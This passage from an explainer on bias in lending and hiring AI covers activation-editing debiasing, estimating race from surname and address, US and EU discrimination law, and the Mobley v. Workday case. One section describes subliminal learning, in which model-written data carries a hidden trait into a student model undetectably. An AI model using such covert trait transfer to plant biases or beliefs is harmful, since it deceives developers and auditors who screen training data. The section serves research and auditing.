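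| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

A general request to be fair and obey the law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. Instructions also changed the reasons the models gave. Llama-3.1-8B cited credit history more often for minority areas when it was told to ignore the neighbourhood, although the prompt contained no credit history. The instructions may have had less effect because the researchers put them in a format that three of the models had not been trained on.

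Removing a candidate's name can reduce bias more than asking a model to ignore it. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score 60 Japanese-style résumés from 1 to 10. Female names raised the score by 0.16 points on average. An instruction to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference, while replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the effect. But GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the requests with a placeholder, so an employer would have to check that the system still works with names hidden. Hiding names also leaves other cues in place. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured anonymous candidates who belonged to an alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory.

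### Editing internal activations

The alternative that Karvonen and Marks tested changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it reads. Models often represent a concept as a direction in these lists, so that moving along it corresponds to, say, a more male-sounding or more female-sounding candidate. Unlike last-layer retraining, the edit leaves the weights alone and adjusts the activations each time the model runs:

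1. Give the model short, artificial descriptions of people that differ in race or gender, and record the average activations for each group.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each number by its usual spread, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find where each group's average falls along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a real résumé, move every activation v to that midpoint along u.

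The last step replaces v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

If the average for White-associated names is 3 along the race direction and the average for Black-associated names is 1, the edit sets the value to 2 for everyone and leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender, at every layer and every word.

In the realistic prompts where instructions had failed, the edit always brought the gap below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also reduced the bias linked to colleges, even though the researchers had found the directions using other cues in artificial text. This suggests that the models represented race similarly whether they inferred it from a name or a college.

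The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder version that set the position along the direction to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In simple prompts that had shown no bias, the edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points.

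This method requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers tested it on the open models, not the commercial ones. The tests covered two races and two genders. The edit removes information along one direction per attribute, and other information about group may remain, as it did when the lender removed the correlation between postcode and group. The researchers also had no record of which candidates would have done the job well, so the experiment shows that similar résumés received similar decisions, not that the model chose the right people. If the model undervalued a skill that is more common among women, removing information about gender would not correct that.

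For an employer that has the model's weights, the edit is still the better supported choice, because it kept working in settings where instructions failed. The employer should test the edit with its own job advertisements and selection rules, since adding one paragraph about the company was enough to undo the effect of the instructions.

### Subliminal learning

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, which adds another route for bias. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from such text even when the text never refers to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

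Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining 10,000 or so answers, without the cat instruction, and ask it to name its favourite animal. It often names cats. In a similar experiment described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student trained on an owl-loving teacher's numbers also mentioned owls when answering everyday questions.

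The student has to start from the same base model as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the two came from different base models. A simplified calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose further training has moved the teacher's weights a small distance d from the starting point. Its outputs on any text then change by about Jd, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. A student that starts from the same point and takes a small training step to match those outputs moves in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

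d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never steps away from the teacher's change, and generally moves towards it, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the argument no longer holds. In the cat experiment, an instruction changed the teacher's behaviour instead of further training, so the calculation is only a guide.

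The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on to the model, but not when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the size of the add-on and on the prompt. In one setting, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, and 12.9% when it used none. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models with the standard method, and none for a more complex idea such as "AI is superior to humans". But *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences about faces as well as animals transferred through an unrelated task with images and numbers, and that the effect grew with the amount of training data.

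A preference for certain faces is closer to discrimination than a fondness for cats is, but it is still far from a biased lending decision. However, the experiments show that a developer can't certify model-written data as clean by reading it. If a lender used a biased model to write practice loan applications and then deleted every mention of race, the remaining text could in principle still pass the bias to another copy of that model. Filtering for biased words or stereotypes would not help, because the text would contain none.

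Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest examining how training data would change a model rather than what the data contain. When they gave the teacher a bias by adding a fixed direction to its activations, the changes that the teacher's numbers would cause in a student's weights were correlated with that direction. This might become a way to screen data, but an auditor would need to know which direction to look for. For now, the lender can record which model wrote each piece of training text, generate that text with a model that has a different base from the one it is training, and audit the finished model's decisions. The audit should use the same instructions and format as the real system, because a trait that appears under one prompt may not appear under another.

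## Using data on protected groups lawfully

Most repairs require the developer to know which group each person belongs to, at least while building or testing the model. Many developers don't have that information. US credit rules generally stop lenders from asking about race or sex unless the loan is a mortgage, and the Internal Revenue Service collects no data on taxpayers' race. Other developers have the data but are afraid to use it because a court might treat the repair itself as discrimination.

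### Estimating race from surname and address

The usual substitute for missing data on race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It takes census figures on the racial makeup of people with each surname and updates them using the person's address. With two groups, the calculation is

odds of belonging to B = odds given the surname × (how common the address is in B / how common it is in A)

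Suppose three quarters of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, so the odds that the applicant does are 3 to 1. The applicant also lives in a postcode that is four times as common in B as in A. This raises the odds to 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. The calculation assumes that surname and postcode are unrelated within each group.

These probabilities can badly distort a measured gap. Suppose the lender in the running example knows only postcodes, so it gives each applicant either an 80% or a 20% chance of belonging to group A. The officers approved 60% of A and 40% of B, so they approved 56% of applicants from one postcode and 44% from the other. If the lender counts every applicant partly in each group, in proportion to these probabilities, it gets approval rates of 53.6% and 46.4%, a gap of 7.2 points when the true gap is 20. If it instead assigns each applicant to the more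 likely group, it measures a gap of 12 points.

Another method is to fit a straight line. Approvals rise by 12 points as the probability of belonging to A goes from 20% to 80%, so they would rise by 20 points between 0% and 100%. That is the right answer here, but a straight line can also greatly overstate a gap:

| Decisions | True gap | Weighted estimate | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
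| The officers', which depend on group but not postcode | 20 points | 7.2 points | 20 points |
| Approve one postcode and refuse the other | 60 points | 60 points | 167 points |
| The original model with a 55% threshold, which uses postcode and school | 60 points | 40.8 points | 113 points |

Elzayn, Black and colleagues, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, explain both errors. Let D be the true gap and f the decision. Let g be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of B, and let p be the estimated probability that a person belongs to A. In a large sample,

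weighted estimate = D − (average covariance of f and g among people with the same p) / variance of g

straight-line estimate = D + (average covariance of f and p within each group) / variance of p

The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability of belonging to A, actual members get more approvals. The second is positive if, within a group, people with a higher estimated probability get more approvals. If the covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the two estimates. If they have opposite signs, the estimates are either both too high or both too low.

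A developer therefore needs to know some people's real group membership to check the signs. Companies can collect it through voluntary surveys, as Meta has done for its advertising system, and researchers have matched tax records to voter rolls that list race. The method assumes that these people are a random sample of the whole population, but volunteers may not be.

Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on models that predict whether people vote, in six southern US states. Each test used 150,000 people, and the researchers looked up the recorded race of only 1,500 of them. The true gap fell within the bounds every time, after allowing for sampling error, and the bounds were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from an earlier method. The earlier method's bounds always ran from −50 to +50 points, so they couldn't show which group was worse off.

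The same idea works for training. The developer limits the straight-line estimate of the gap, which is calculated from everyone's probabilities, and uses the small sample to keep both covariances on the same side of zero. On the Florida data, an unconstrained model had gaps of 21 to 29 points, depending on the measure. This method met its target there in all 12 experiments, while training with a constraint on the small sample alone never did. Accuracy fell noticeably as the limits tightened, though often no more than with the other methods. The models in these experiments predicted whether someone had voted. If a lender's labels are biased, better estimates of race would not correct them.

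### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people differently because of a protected attribute. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, by state attorneys general, gives the example of a rule that women can't be police officers. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral policy harms one group disproportionately and without adequate justification.

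Inherited bias is usually a matter of disparate impact. A lender that trains a model on old approvals, without giving it anyone's race, may have no wish to discriminate. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) argues that laws against disparate treatment are inadequate because they usually require intent. President Trump's April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability is based instead on the worry that the threat of lawsuits pushes businesses to balance their decisions by race.

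A repair can reduce the risk of one kind of claim and raise the risk of the other:

| When the developer uses group data | Examples | Risk of a disparate-treatment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Never, or only to test the model | Predicting illness instead of cost; reviewing all old applications blind; dropping or adjusting a proxy | Lowest |
| During training | Reweighing; fairness constraints; train-then-mask | Unsettled |
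| At each decision | Group as an input; separate thresholds | Highest |

Better labels are the safest repair if the developer applies one standard to everyone. Raising only group B's labels, as the lender did after its small audit, belongs in the second row, even though the audit justified it. A proxy adjuster that learns from group data also belongs there.

Separate thresholds are especially risky in hiring. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The law on training-side repairs is less clear. Two applicants with the same inputs get the same score, but the developer chose the model partly for its effect on groups. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because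 of their racial pattern. The Court required strong evidence that keeping the results would have exposed the city to disparate-impact liability. It also accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. By analogy, repairing a model before it scores anyone should be easier to defend than discarding its results afterwards, but the case was not about software.

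### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A disparate-impact case typically has three steps. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, the defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate need, and the claimant can still win by showing that an available alternative would serve the need with less harm. For a model, the alternative may simply be another model. Many models can be about equally accurate and still make different decisions about individuals, so developers search for one with a smaller gap:

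1. Train many models with different inputs, settings or fairness penalties.
2. Measure each model's accuracy and gap on people held back from training.
3. Discard models that fall more than a chosen amount below the best accuracy.
4. Pick the remaining model with the smallest gap, and test it on new people, because a small gap among hundreds of models may be luck.

Suppose the lender's records also grade each application as strong or weak, as in the section on fairness constraints, and that grade is unrelated to postcode and school within each group. The lender approves everyone who scores above 50%:

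| Inputs | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Accuracy on officers' labels | Accuracy on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade, postcode and school | 72% | 27% | 63.5% | 59.8% |
| Grade only | 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 70% |

The first model refuses strong applicants whose postcode and school are both typical of group B. Dropping both inputs closes a gap of 45 points but lowers accuracy on the officers' labels by one point. A lender that tolerated a loss of only half a point would reject the better model, even though it is 10 points more accurate when judged on repayment. A lender should therefore run the search on audited cases where it can.

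### US law in December 2026

In April 2024, several federal agencies warned that data sets reflecting historical bias could lead to unlawful discrimination, in a statement listed by the Justice Department (*Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights*, 2024). Federal policy reversed in 2025, when an executive order made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission stopped investigating cases based solely on disparate impact on 30 September 2025. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission ended its own disparate-impact enforcement in August 2026.

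These decisions change what agencies enforce but do not amend the statutes. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under the main federal laws on employment, age discrimination at work and housing, so people can still sue on that basis.

The law on credit is less certain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026 and provides that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Under earlier official commentary, neutral factors in credit-scoring systems could face such claims. The bureau argues that the Act contains no language about effects and that regulators had relied solely on congressional reports from the 1970s. However, one of those reports states that courts and agencies may look at the effects of a creditor's practices.

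The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Two lawsuits challenge the rule. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes one in Washington, D.C., and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced another in Massachusetts on 29 October. A lender that relies on the rule could lose its protection if the courts disagree with the bureau. Mortgage lenders remain subject to the Fair Housing Act.

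Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026. They maintain that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that state protections still apply. They also recommend that organisations collect data to check their own practices. The guidance shows where lenders and employers should expect enforcement, though it creates no new obligations.

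Some states are adding their own rules, and the same hiring model could break the law in one state but not in another. New Jersey's rules cover both employment and lending and, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*, explain how disparate impact analysis applies to automated hiring tools. Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* reports that from 1 January 2027 Illinois will ban employment criteria that have discriminatory effects, even if the effects are unintended. Texas's AI law, by contrast, prohibits intentional discrimination, and under a clause quoted by the National Law Review, a disparate impact alone does not prove intent.

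### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include most systems for recruiting workers or judging people's creditworthiness. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

Several of its requirements correspond to the faults described earlier. Developers must document where data came from and how people labelled them. They must also state what they assume the data measure, so the lender would have to acknowledge that approving a loan does not mean it was repaid. Finally, they must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs, and take appropriate steps to correct them.

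Checking for bias may require sensitive data, such as race or health, which EU data-protection law normally restricts. The EU AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This does not authorise a lender to use race when deciding on a loan. Developers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, prevent other organisations from accessing the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Sex and age are not in the specially protected categories, so the ordinary data-protection rules apply to them.

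The original Act applied these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them for hiring and credit systems until as late as 2 December 2027. It also proposed extending the permission for sensitive data to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems built by others. The starting date and the scope of the permission depend on the final amendment, so developers should check the current consolidated text of the Act for both.

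### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on AI hiring shows how hard it can be to prove discriminatory outcomes. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to process job applications, alleging disparate impact by race, age and disability. Workday did not employ the applicants, but in July 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action. In June 2026, it let claims under California law proceed.

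More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

The claimants have to show that Workday's tools scored or screened them, that the tools put a protected group at a disadvantage, and that the tools caused the difference. Workday disputes all three. It argues that there is no evidence its AI features assessed most of the people who joined the case, and that the employers' recruiters made the decisions. It describes three separate features, built by two companies on different data, which each customer switches on and configures. It also argues that the claimants' expert did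 not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

Workday adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the tools made no difference. If a biased tool cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 5%, most would be rejected or ignored either way. Comparing success rates by age, with and without the tools, would be much more informative. Surnames and addresses would not reveal the missing ages, though graduation dates on résumés might give rough estimates.

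The claimants also allege that the tools rely on biased training data or copy past discriminatory hiring (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A disparate-impact claim doesn't require proof of where the bias came from, and biased training data would not by itself prove that any applicant lost a job. But the source of the bias can help explain how a tool caused a disparity. It can also undermine the employer's defence, because a score that predicts past managers' choices may be a poor measure of who would do the job well. In the race and sex claims, a model trained on a better label could be the less discriminatory alternative. The federal age law is less helpful to claimants because the employer needs only a reasonable factor other than age and doesn't have to show that no better alternative existed.
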